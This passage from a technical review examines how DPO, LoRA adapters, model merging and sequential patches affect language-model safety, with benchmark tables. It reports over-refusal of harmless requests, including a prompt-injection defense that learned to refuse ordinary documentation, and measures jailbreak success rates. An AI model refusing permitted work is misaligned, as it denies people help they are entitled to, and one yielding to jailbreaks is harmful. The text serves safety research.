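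The study did not include full fine-tuning, so these results do not show that LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. They also do not show which method would learn best from safety data, because a method that barely changes a model will preserve its existing safety but may be poor at adding more.

The good results for IA3 are interesting because its changes are not necessarily low-rank. If IA3 multiplies each output of a matrix W by its own factor, it changes the matrix by:

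$$\Delta W = \big(\text{diag}(s)-I\big)\,W$$

Here s is the list of factors, diag(s) is the diagonal matrix of those factors, and I is the identity matrix. If no factor is exactly 1, this change has the same rank as W, so a low-rank limit cannot explain why IA3 preserved safety.

Training few parameters cannot be the full explanation either, since prompt tuning often trains even fewer. Where the change is made may matter more. Prompt tuning puts a learned prompt before every request, much as a jailbreak wraps text around a harmful question. This could make the input unlike those on which the model learned to refuse. The study did not test this explanation.

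The starting model also made a large difference. Llama's safety stayed fairly stable and Qwen's improved modestly, while Gemma's fell the most and Mistral's varied the most. In a smaller extension with 96 more models trained on code, safety generally fell compared with the starting models but did not differ significantly from safety after matched training on conversations. A developer who uses DPO only to improve helpfulness should still run safety tests afterward, even with LoRA and harmless data.

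## How much of the trade-off comes from DPO itself?

An adapter limits how the weights can change, but the DPO loss determines what those changes are optimized for. Training with this loss on safety data can make a model comply with harmful requests, even when every preference pair favors a refusal. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

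The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is therefore the same if the chosen response rises by 2 nats and the rejected one falls by 3, or if the chosen response falls by 5 nats and the rejected one falls by 10. In the second case, the chosen response ends up about 150 times less likely than before training.

When the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers gain it. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a harmful request: refusal A (60 percent), refusal B (30 percent), a harmful answer (5 percent) and an irrelevant one (5 percent). A developer marks A as chosen and B as rejected. If training lowers their log-probabilities by 5 and 10 nats, A falls to 0.4 percent and B to almost zero. If the other two answers keep their relative shares, each rises to nearly 50 percent, so training on a preference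 between two refusals has made the harmful answer about ten times as likely. A real model can word a refusal in many ways, so the harm depends on whether similar refusals also become less likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. This is harmless when the probability moves to other good responses, which may be why DPO often improves general chat anyway.

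The gradient shows when to expect it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small step of plain gradient descent moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to:

$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

A DPO update lowers the chosen response's log-probability if the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses point in similar directions and the rejected one, $g_l$, is long enough. For example, if the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the rejected response's by 2.4. The gap between them widens, so the loss still falls.

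Razin and colleagues derived a similar score, CHES, that can be computed without training. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512. The probability of chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

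Experiments with one-word answers show that training a model to prefer one answer can shift probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. In a simplified picture, a model places words on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes its internal state by the difference between their positions, −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, which is toward agreement. Each word's score changes by its position times 0.5, so "Never" loses 0.75, "No" loses 0.5 and "Yes" gains 0.5. When Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on this preference, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

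The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

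Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen response, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising refusal rates above their starting level. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer. A developer can also check for displacement in the values that Hugging Face's trainer logs for the chosen responses. At β = 0.1, an average of −0.5 means these responses have fallen by 5 nats in log-probability.

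### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Pairs with a clear contrast carry a different risk. If every chosen response is a refusal and every rejected one complies, a model can satisfy every pair by refusing everything. The reference model only weakly limits this, because the loss compares it with the trained model only on the training pairs.

The source of the refusals seems to matter. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of refusal as the chosen response while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. Refusals written by people were improbable under the SFT model, and training toward them inflated the refusal rate and caused severe forgetting. Refusals that the SFT model wrote itself, when given a system prompt to refuse, avoided both problems. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. However, self-written responses are not enough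 to make DPO safe, because Razin and colleagues' models also wrote their own and DPO was still unsafe.

A model can also learn the wrong cue for refusing. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines SecAlign, a defense that uses DPO to teach agents to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. The paper reports that after training on 30,000 preference examples, the model also refused ordinary technical documentation containing phrases such as "disable authentication for internal APIs". It had learned to react to certain words in a security context.

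With general chat data, DPO can weaken refusals instead. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on people's votes between chatbot answers lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 points compared with the rate after SFT. The rate fell by 6.8 points in a version of the model that had seen safety-related text late in pretraining. The objective was the same in each case, so whether DPO produces too many refusals or too few depends largely on the preference data.

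### SafeDPO changes the pairs and adds a margin

People sometimes prefer an unsafe response because it is more informative. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use a safety label on each response to correct such pairs before training. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, they swap them. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They also subtract a margin m inside the loss when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one:

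$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] - m\big)$$

The margin has a large effect on training, although Kim and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the ideal solution. With their settings of m = 10 and β = 0.1, the factor that controls the size of each pair's update stays above 0.99 until the gap reaches 50 nats. Under plain DPO, it would be below 0.01 at that gap. For much of training, SafeDPO is therefore close to the plain unlikelihood method that made Rafailov and colleagues' summaries collapse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this danger for very large margins and found that m = 50 reduced helpfulness.

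They trained a 7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness and safety labels. Their listed settings include no adapter, and the learning rate of 0.000001 and the 16 large GPUs suggest full fine-tuning, though they do not state it. These are the results on XSTest:

| Training method | Unsafe prompts answered safely | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 14.5% | 0% |
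| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeRLHF (uses PPO) | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers but refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 10 for DPO trained on harmlessness preferences. On prompts from the training dataset's test set, 97.2 percent of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, compared with 76.8 percent for that DPO model. SafeDPO also scored higher for helpfulness, at 4.9 versus 1.0, on a scale where the SFT model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness preferences scores 10.

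Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's improvement more to reordering preference pairs than to the margin. But adding the margin to ordinary DPO trained on harmlessness preferences achieved most of that improvement, raising the share of harmless responses to 93.9 percent and helpfulness to 3.4. SafeDPO without a margin was also very safe, so either change alone may produce most of the gain.

Comparing DPO with SafeRLHF helps separate the effects of DPO from those of preference training in general. SafeRLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses PPO to balance the two. On XSTest, it did 3 points better on safety and 0.8 points better on over-refusal than DPO trained on harmlessness preferences, so that DPO model is not on the frontier. These gaps are small, so dropping the reward model does not seem to explain much of the trade-off.

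Human raters judged 43 percent of the SFT model's responses safe and 87 percent helpful. For SafeRLHF and SafeDPO, they judged about 94 percent safe and 50 percent helpful. Many of the questions were harmful, so some of the lost helpfulness was help the developers wanted to remove. The raters did not evaluate plain DPO, and the main experiments did not measure general capability.

### Balanced DPO weights the two responses differently

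Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, suspect that DPO overfits to whichever response a model finds easier to relate to the prompt. They measure this with mutual information, I, which is how much reading the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the words of the response. Balanced DPO then gives the easier response less weight:

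$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda_w\Delta(y_w)-\lambda_l\Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \lambda_w=\frac{2I_l^{\,a}}{I_w^{\,a}+I_l^{\,a}}, \quad \lambda_l=\frac{2I_w^{\,a}}{I_w^{\,a}+I_l^{\,a}}$$

The constant a is 1.5. Another factor keeps the overall size of each update the same as in plain DPO. If the chosen response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, $\lambda_w$ is 0.52 and $\lambda_l$ is 1.48.

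With those weights and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.26 when the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected response's falls by 10, but 0.46 when the chosen response's rises by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 3. The weighted loss therefore favors the outcome in which both responses become less likely. Zhao and colleagues found that chosen responses to unsafe prompts usually had the higher mutual information, so this method may encourage displacement and is worth checking for it.

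Their results show no obvious harm from it. They trained on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. StrongReject consists of plain harmful requests, and PAIR uses another language model to refine jailbreaks. Both columns give the share of safe outcomes:

| Model | StrongReject | PAIR | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-7B**, before | 80.5% | 58% | 71.2% |
| DPO | 84.0% | 76% | 72.3% |
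| Balanced DPO | 92.0% | 80% | 72.7% |
| **Mistral-7B v0.3**, before | 47.1% | 32% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 70.3% | 72% | 39.8% |
| Balanced DPO | 73.5% | 80% | 38.7% |
| **Vicuna-7B v1.5**, before | 67.5% | 44% | 16.1% |
| DPO | 78.9% | 56% | 16.6% |
| Balanced DPO | 85.6% | 58% | 16.5% |

Balanced DPO was safer than plain DPO in every comparison, with almost no difference in mathematics. The safety gaps on PAIR amount to only one to four of its 50 prompts. Plain DPO did not reduce mathematics scores, which is evidence that the DPO objective does not inherently reduce capability.

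SafeDPO gained only about 2 points over DPO on StrongReject in these experiments. That makes sense because Zhao and colleagues had already selected pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one for every harmful prompt, so SafeDPO had no pairs to swap.

They do not say whether they used adapters or full fine-tuning. They trained on a single A800, which has at most 80 GB of memory, while standard full fine-tuning of a 7B model with DPO needs about 126 GB. So they probably used an adapter or some other memory-saving method.

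They also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so the safer models may simply refuse more often. *DOG-DPO* (2026) raises the same possibility about its own safety gains and checks it with the safe half of XSTest. It counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, while Kim and colleagues count it as a full one, so over-refusal rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Suan penalizes movement in either direction

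Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, address displacement directly. Their loss has two parts:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}+\tau\Big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\frac{\Delta(y)}{2}$$

The first part compares the responses under the current model alone. If the chosen response is already 5 nats more likely than the rejected one, the update factor with τ = 1 is 0.002, whereas in plain DPO it starts at 0.5 for every pair. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore have little effect on training with Suan.

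The second part adds a penalty when a response's log-probability moves away from the reference model's in either direction. Before multiplying by β, this penalty is 6.1 for the falls of 5 and 10 nats and 1.3 for the rise of 2 and fall of 3. The two outcomes have the same loss under plain DPO, but different losses once the penalty is added.

All the methods in this study used QLoRA with rank 16. Cherednichenko and Klypa started from eight pretrained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave each one SFT on general instructions, and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the responses instead of an ever larger one. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. These are averages over the eight models:

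| Method | HarmBench attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | MMLU | AlpacaEval quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 59.0% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 54.6% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 49.9% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 57.7% | 4.4 |

With the same adapter, replacing DPO with Suan cut the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench from 32 to 4 percent. Suan also preserved more knowledge and gave better answers. But attacks succeeded more often against Suan than against DPO in 31 of Cherednichenko and Klypa's 32 comparisons, which does not fit their claim that Suan is safer. Suan therefore makes a different trade-off between safety and helpfulness, probably a more useful one for a general assistant.

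The settings may exaggerate DPO's problems. The learning rate was 0.0002 with α = 16, which makes the first updates 20 times as large as in Mou and colleagues' DPO adapters, which lost almost no capability. The rate is also 200 times Kim and colleagues' rate for SafeDPO, far more than the usual tenfold increase for LoRA. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's own constants on some of the tests they report, but left the other methods at their published defaults.

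DPO's MMLU score for DeepSeek-7B also needs caution. It fell from 31.2 to 19.7 percent, below the level of guessing, which suggests refusals or badly formatted answers. Even without that model, DPO's average loss is 3.4 points instead of 4.4, so using an adapter does not guarantee that DPO will leave capability intact.

### Six objectives with the same adapter

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with six objectives, using the same tasks, learning rate and number of tokens for each. The training data covered school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They tested how much safety the models would lose while learning these tasks, and were not trying to make them safer.

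With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, attack success differed little between objectives. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, models trained with SFT and DPO were the most vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained with ORPO were the least vulnerable. ORPO combines SFT on the chosen response with a preference term and uses no reference model.

ORPO's safety came with weaker performance in mathematics. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the Llama model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7 percent and solved 60.0 percent of GSM8K problems. Inoculation prompting is a form of SFT in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior, in the hope that the model will then show it only on request. With this method, the figures were 9.3 and 73.5 percent. Most developers would gladly accept a 0.6-point higher attack success rate for a 13.5-point gain on GSM8K.

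The average differences are smaller than the paper's conclusions suggest. Across all attacks and training lengths, the mathematics models had average attack success rates of 8.5 percent with SFT, 9.1 with DPO and 6.8 with ORPO. The highest rate, 11.5 percent, came from SFT with a penalty on drift, which Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend for limiting vulnerability. On the other three datasets, every objective averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with overlapping error ranges. Averaging over training lengths can hide differences that appear late, but it also shows how much the main result depends on the longest runs.

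The printed formulas add to the uncertainty because the DPO loss omits the reference model and the drift penalty has a minus sign that would reward drift. These may be typing errors, but if the code matches the formulas, the experiment did not test standard DPO. The data also differed slightly between methods, because DPO and ORPO received rejected responses as well, some of them unsafe.

ORPO's result fits Razin and colleagues' finding that an SFT term can counter displacement, but adding one is not a reliable fix. Zhao and colleagues tested CPO, which also adds an SFT term and drops the reference model. On Mistral, the CPO-trained model answered 51.4 percent of StrongReject prompts safely, compared with 70.3 percent for the DPO-trained model. SimPO, which has neither an SFT term nor a reference model, reached 61.1 percent and lost 7.7 points on GSM8K. Poor tuning may explain some of these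 differences, because each model used a single learning rate for all methods. None of these comparisons includes KTO, a popular alternative that learns from individual responses labeled good or bad.

### Is the objective or the adapter responsible?

Mou and colleagues varied both the training objective and the use of an adapter on the same models. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B trained using DPO and an adapter, replacing DPO with refusal training changed attack success on WildJailbreak more than replacing the adapter with full fine-tuning did. Replacing the adapter changed the mathematics score more. On that model, the objective therefore mattered more for safety and the adapter more for capability, although the adapter's advantage may come largely from learning less.

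The evidence that the DPO objective and its data are responsible is stronger for over-refusal. DPO with a rank-16 adapter caused over-refusal in all eight models that Cherednichenko and Klypa tested, while other losses mostly avoided it with the same adapter and preference data. None of these studies compared over-refusal after DPO with an adapter and after DPO with full fine-tuning, so the adapter could still make it somewhat better or worse. A developer whose DPO adapter refuses too much should therefore check the preference pairs, the learning rate and the loss before the rank.

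## Can mixing data or combining adapters give both safety and helpfulness?

A developer with preference pairs for both harmlessness and helpfulness can train one adapter on all of them, train a separate adapter for each goal and merge the two, or train for one goal after the other. The same decision comes up whenever a deployed model needs another safety fix. Mixing the data is the simplest option, but it has failed badly with DPO.

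### Training one adapter on both kinds of pairs

In one experiment, *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* combined the harmless and helpful pairs from BeaverTails. Mistral-7b-Instruct had a toxicity score of 1.273 before training, where higher is safer. DPO with QLoRA raised the score to 3.520 when trained on the harmless pairs and 2.170 when trained on the helpful pairs. Training on both sets together lowered it to −0.025, leaving the model less safe than before training. SFT on the combined data also scored lower than SFT on either set, but the drop was smaller, to 0.991 compared with 1.981 and 1.145.

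Thakkar and colleagues suggest that the mixture contained conflicting responses to similar prompts. The way they built the two sets even allows direct contradictions. When annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the helpful set marks the unsafe response as chosen and the harmless set marks the safe one. If g is how far training has widened the log-probability gap between the two responses, the two copies of the pair together add this to the loss:

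$$-\log\sigma(\beta g)-\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

This sum is lowest at g = 0, so the two copies cancel and hold the model where it started.

Opposite labels that cancel out would weaken training, but they would not push the score below its starting point. Exact contradictions should also have been rare. Each run used about 11,200 pairs from two sets totaling 344,019. With random sampling, only about 50 to 100 pairs in a run would appear in the samples from both sets, and not all of those would have opposite labels.

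A more likely cause is conflict between different preference pairs with similar prompts. DPO lowers the probability of safe responses in some of these pairs and unsafe responses in others. Likelihood displacement may then move probability to text that neither dataset contains. This is only a hypothesis, and inspecting the mixed model's outputs would be a good first test.

### Deleting conflicts or settling them

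Later work confirms that conflicting preferences make DPO less effective. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that DPO on a full dataset got much worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose, while selecting pairs first kept results stable. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) trained one LLaMA-2-7B model per preference with DPO and averaged their weights. When 90 percent of the pairs conflicted, the frontier of averaged models stayed close to the original model's performance, as expected if conflicting preferences cancel each other out.

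Deleting every conflict also has a drawback, because in the same experiments, data with fewer conflicts generally gave a narrower range of trade-offs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that 50 to 60 percent of the pairs its method selected from PKU-SafeRLHF were conflicting, and that these conflicting pairs were useful for training. This makes sense, because a model needs to learn which goal comes first when the more helpful answer is unsafe.

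A developer can keep these pairs by resolving each conflict before training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a "safe-first" rule as a simple baseline. If both responses are harmless, the more helpful one becomes the chosen response. Otherwise, the chosen response is the one preferred for harmlessness. DPO then trains on one label per pair instead of two that may conflict. SafeDPO handles conflicts in a similar way.

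Mixed data can cause problems even when the labels are consistent. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) points out that blended datasets usually label each pair for only one goal. Safety pairs then do not train the model to prefer an informative refusal to a stock phrase, so it defaults to the stock phrase and becomes less helpful. Reweighting the goals, as GA-LoRA does, cannot add the missing information.

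### How merging works

Merging avoids contradictory training signals because each adapter learns from only one set of preferences. The developer then adds both changes to the original matrix:

$$W' = W + c_1B_1A_1 + c_2B_2A_2$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of each adapter. The combined change from two rank-16 adapters has rank at most 32. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately is a mistake, because the product then contains the cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which neither training run produced.

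Thakkar and colleagues tried two merging methods. Slerp, or spherical linear interpolation, moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. Halfway along, for two vectors a and b of equal length with an angle Ω between them, it gives:

$$\frac{a+b}{2\cos(\Omega/2)}$$

Averaging two vectors of equal length at a right angle shrinks the result to 71 percent of their length, while Slerp preserves the length. But two fine-tuned copies of the same model have nearly parallel weight vectors, so applying Slerp to whole models is almost the same as averaging them, which halves each adapter's change.

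DARE sets a random share p of the entries in each model's weight changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, one entry in ten is kept and multiplied by ten, so the expected change stays the same but the two models' changes rarely overlap. The study combined DARE with TIES, which resolves the remaining overlaps by keeping only the changes that have the dominant sign.

### What merging achieved

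These are the QLoRA results for Mistral-7b-Instruct, with the Slerp rows labeled as in the paper:

| Mistral-7b-Instruct | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate | Toxicity score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, harmless pairs | 51.8% | 7.7% | 1.98 |
| SFT, helpful pairs | 51.9% | 8.1% | 1.15 |
| DPO, harmless pairs | 52.9% | 13.0% | 3.52 |
| DPO, helpful pairs | 53.5% | 15.3% | 2.17 |
| DPO, both sets mixed | 53.1% | not given | −0.03 |
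| "Slerp-SFT" | 53.0% | 9.0% | 3.31 |
| "Slerp-DPO" | 52.4% | 8.2% | 1.87 |
| DARE, two SFT models | 52.5% | 8.2% | 2.21 |
| DARE, two DPO models | 53.4% | 15.7% | 3.72 |
| DARE, all four models | 53.8% | 9.4% | 2.94 |

Merging the two DPO models with DARE produced a model as helpful as one and as safe as the other. Its slightly higher scores could be due to chance, since 0.4 points on AlpacaEval is three questions. The difference between merging and mixed training is large, though. With the same two sets of preferences, merging the models gave a toxicity score of 3.72, while training on the mixed data gave −0.03.

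The labels on the two Slerp rows look swapped. This is clearest for the pretrained Mistral-7b, where the row labeled "Slerp-SFT" has a toxicity score of −9.1 and a win rate of 2.2 percent. The two SFT models supposedly merged to make it scored 1.9 and 1.6 for toxicity and won about 7 percent of comparisons, while the two DPO models scored −3.7 and −9.4 and won about 4 percent. The row labeled "Slerp-DPO" scored 1.6 and won 7.7 percent, like the SFT models. If the labels are swapped, merging the instruction-tuned DPO models with Slerp lowered their win rate by at least 4 points and kept most of their safety.

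Thakkar and colleagues' claim that merging all four models performed best holds for MMLU on the instruction-tuned model and Big-Bench Hard on the pretrained one, but the leads were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. On the instruction-tuned model, the four-way merge was less safe than the merge of two DPO models and won far fewer AlpacaEval comparisons. Merging also did not make up for poor component models. Using DARE to merge the two DPO versions of the pretrained Mistral-7b produced a model that scored −8.6 for toxicity.

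### Is merging generally better than mixing?

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 methods of merging models with three ways of choosing mixed data. They used DPO with full fine-tuning rather than adapters, and scored each model by its average relative gain in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best data mixture gained 10.2 percent and the best merge, which used their own method, gained 15.0 percent. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gains were 1.5 and 3.4 percent.

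The harmlessness score averages SaladBench, a safety test, with OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. The larger lead on Llama came from less over-refusal. The best merge scored 69.3 on OR-Bench, compared with 50.1 for the best mixture and 27.0 for the original model. On SaladBench, it scored 89.9, slightly below the mixture's 92.1. On Mistral, the best merge did better on both tests.

Simple weight averaging did worse than the best data mixture on both models, so a developer can't assume that every merging method will beat good data selection.

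Merging can also damage abilities that neither adapter was meant to change. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), naive merging of LoRA adapters lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. Task arithmetic, which scales down the changes before adding them, caused no measurable loss on GSM8K with a scale of 0.5. None of the adapters had clearly improved GSM8K, so this result shows only that the merge did little harm. DARE did worst in a Mistral merge, despite its success in Thakkar and colleagues' study. The audit also found that two of four candidate Mistral adapters did not match the version of the base model they were to be merged into, and the mismatch produced no warning.

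Scaling down a merge protects general capability but may also weaken a safety adapter. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns of this dilution and recommends reporting the worst result among the merged tasks as well as the average. If a merge kept all of a coding gain but only 40 percent of a safety gain, the 70 percent average would hide the safety loss.

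Dilution can be avoided. A follow-up by Thakkar's group, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), merged models specialized in one field with the changes that alignment had made to a general model. The merged models were about as safe as the aligned one and lost little of their specialist skill.

### Does a safety gain survive later training?

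Training for one goal after the other is the usual practice when new data arrives after the first adapter is finished. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested it using DPO with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second stage continued training the first stage's adapter, with the first-stage model as its reference. The table gives the share of held-out pairs for which the model had moved toward the chosen response since before the first stage, so 50 percent means no overall change:

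| Data and order | Harmlessness, after stage 1 | Harmlessness, after stage 2 | Helpfulness, after stage 1 | Helpfulness, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless first | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful first | 41.1% | 59.7% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless first | 95.6% | 95.9% | 51.4% | 58.7% |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness first gave slightly better final results for both goals. The average margin in favor of harmless responses retained 76 percent of its first-stage gain after helpfulness training. When helpfulness came first, its margin retained only 31 percent of its gain after harmlessness training. Plaut's agents showed the same asymmetry. On PKU-SafeRLHF, later helpfulness training did not weaken the harmlessness preference, so forgetting depends heavily on the data.

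These scores compare the probabilities of fixed responses and do not show what the models would write. Training on ordinary tasks may also reduce safety more than training on helpful preference pairs does. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety fell more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the gradients and adapter changes in the second stage of training were nearly orthogonal to those for the first goal, yet the model still forgot part of what it had learned on HH-RLHF. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small step, so directions that look independent at one point can still interfere over many steps. Orthogonal adapters therefore do not guarantee that a model will retain its safety training.

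### Safety patches in rounds

In the three-round test by Mou and colleagues, each round added new kinds of attack to the training data. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak, together with the results of training on all 15 kinds at once:

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA refusal training | 40.05% | 32.55% | 21.70% | 14.55% | 7.80% |
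| Qwen2.5-7B, full DPO | 40.05% | 33.45% | 22.90% | 21.35% | 15.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA refusal training | 18.30% | 10.80% | 5.75% | 1.50% | 0.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full DPO | 18.30% | 12.30% | 10.70% | 8.65% | 6.45% |

The LoRA models became safer in every round and lost less than a point on MMLU. But this does not show that LoRA is better than full fine-tuning for repeated patches, because the LoRA models used refusal training while the fully fine-tuned models used DPO. Refusal training also produced much safer models than DPO in the single LoRA runs, so it alone could explain the lead. Repeated rounds of LoRA with DPO, or of full fine-tuning with refusal training, would separate the two effects. Full DPO didn't damage Qwen's knowledge either, with a final MMLU score of 69.75 percent compared with 69.83 for LoRA.

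Training in rounds also left all the models less safe than training on everything at once. A developer who still has the earlier data may therefore do better to retrain one adapter on all the data than to keep adding patches. Mou and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks came from a fixed collection, while real attackers change their methods in response to each fix.

Every round in this test taught roughly the same behavior, refusing a disguised harmful request. Patches for different problems can conflict more. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained patches for toxic language, then gender bias, then harmful requests on Llama-2-7B. Their patches are learned prompts, not LoRA adapters, and training used SFT followed by DPO:

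| Llama-2-7B | Prompts that drew toxic text | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 10% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | not given |
| One patch, trained on each problem in turn | 85% | 94% |
| Stacked patches, earlier ones frozen | 93% | 100% |
| Average of three separate patches | 99% | 8% |

The last round worked very well, but most of the earlier reduction in toxicity disappeared. Freezing the earlier patches did not help, because a new patch can change how the model responds to the old ones. Averaging the learned prompts failed completely, but this is weak evidence about LoRA merges, because adding changes to weights is quite different. The loss of earlier gains is a good reason to repeat every old safety test after each new patch.

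Those tests should compare the model with the original safe version, not just the version from the previous round. *SafeAnchor* (2026) aims to keep the safety score after every adaptation within a small tolerance of the original score. If a developer instead allowed a 2 percent loss relative to the previous round, ten rounds could remove about 18 percent of the original score.

### Protecting safety when a new adapter arrives

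The most direct protection is to include safety examples when training the new adapter. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) acknowledges that this works but says it is often impractical, since the person with the trained adapter may lack good safety data or no longer have the original task data. When old examples are available, replaying them during new training can help. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several continual-learning methods on three model families and three tasks. The methods consistently gave lower attack success rates than standard fine-tuning. The best was DER, a replay method that also trains the model to match its earlier outputs on the stored examples.

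*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) protects earlier preferences by restricting which directions the next update can use. After training a low-rank safety update, the method uses SVD to find that update's strongest directions and excludes them from the next update. It then tests how many of the remaining directions it can strengthen before a safety reward changes by more than a set tolerance, and confines the next preference's updates to those directions. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 14 percent over the best competing method when aligning for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

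The test against a safety reward is valuable because orthogonality alone did not prevent forgetting in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. The mathematical guarantee is less convincing because it assumes that the safety score never curves downward around the current weights. A model that has just finished safety training is probably near a peak, where even a step in an unreserved direction can lower the score.

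CSULoRA, the May 2026 method from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, repairs an adapter after training. It splits the adapter's change into four blocks, depending on whether each part lies along the alignment directions on the input side, the output side, both or neither. It keeps the block that matches on both sides and multiplies each of the others by:

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{both}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

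E is the sum of a block's squared entries. Suppose E is 1 for the block that matches on both sides, 1 for each of the two that match on one side, and 7 for the one that matches on neither. The reference value is then 1.5, so CSULoRA keeps 60 percent of each one-sided block and 18 percent of the block that matches on neither side.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared it with SafeLoRA and four other protective methods after SFT on data with some unsafe examples. SPLoRA removes the adapter from layers where it seems to threaten safety. SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module, AlignGuard penalizes harmful drift during training, and RESTA adds a safety vector back to the finished model. The IFEval columns give the change in instruction following relative to ordinary LoRA, in points:

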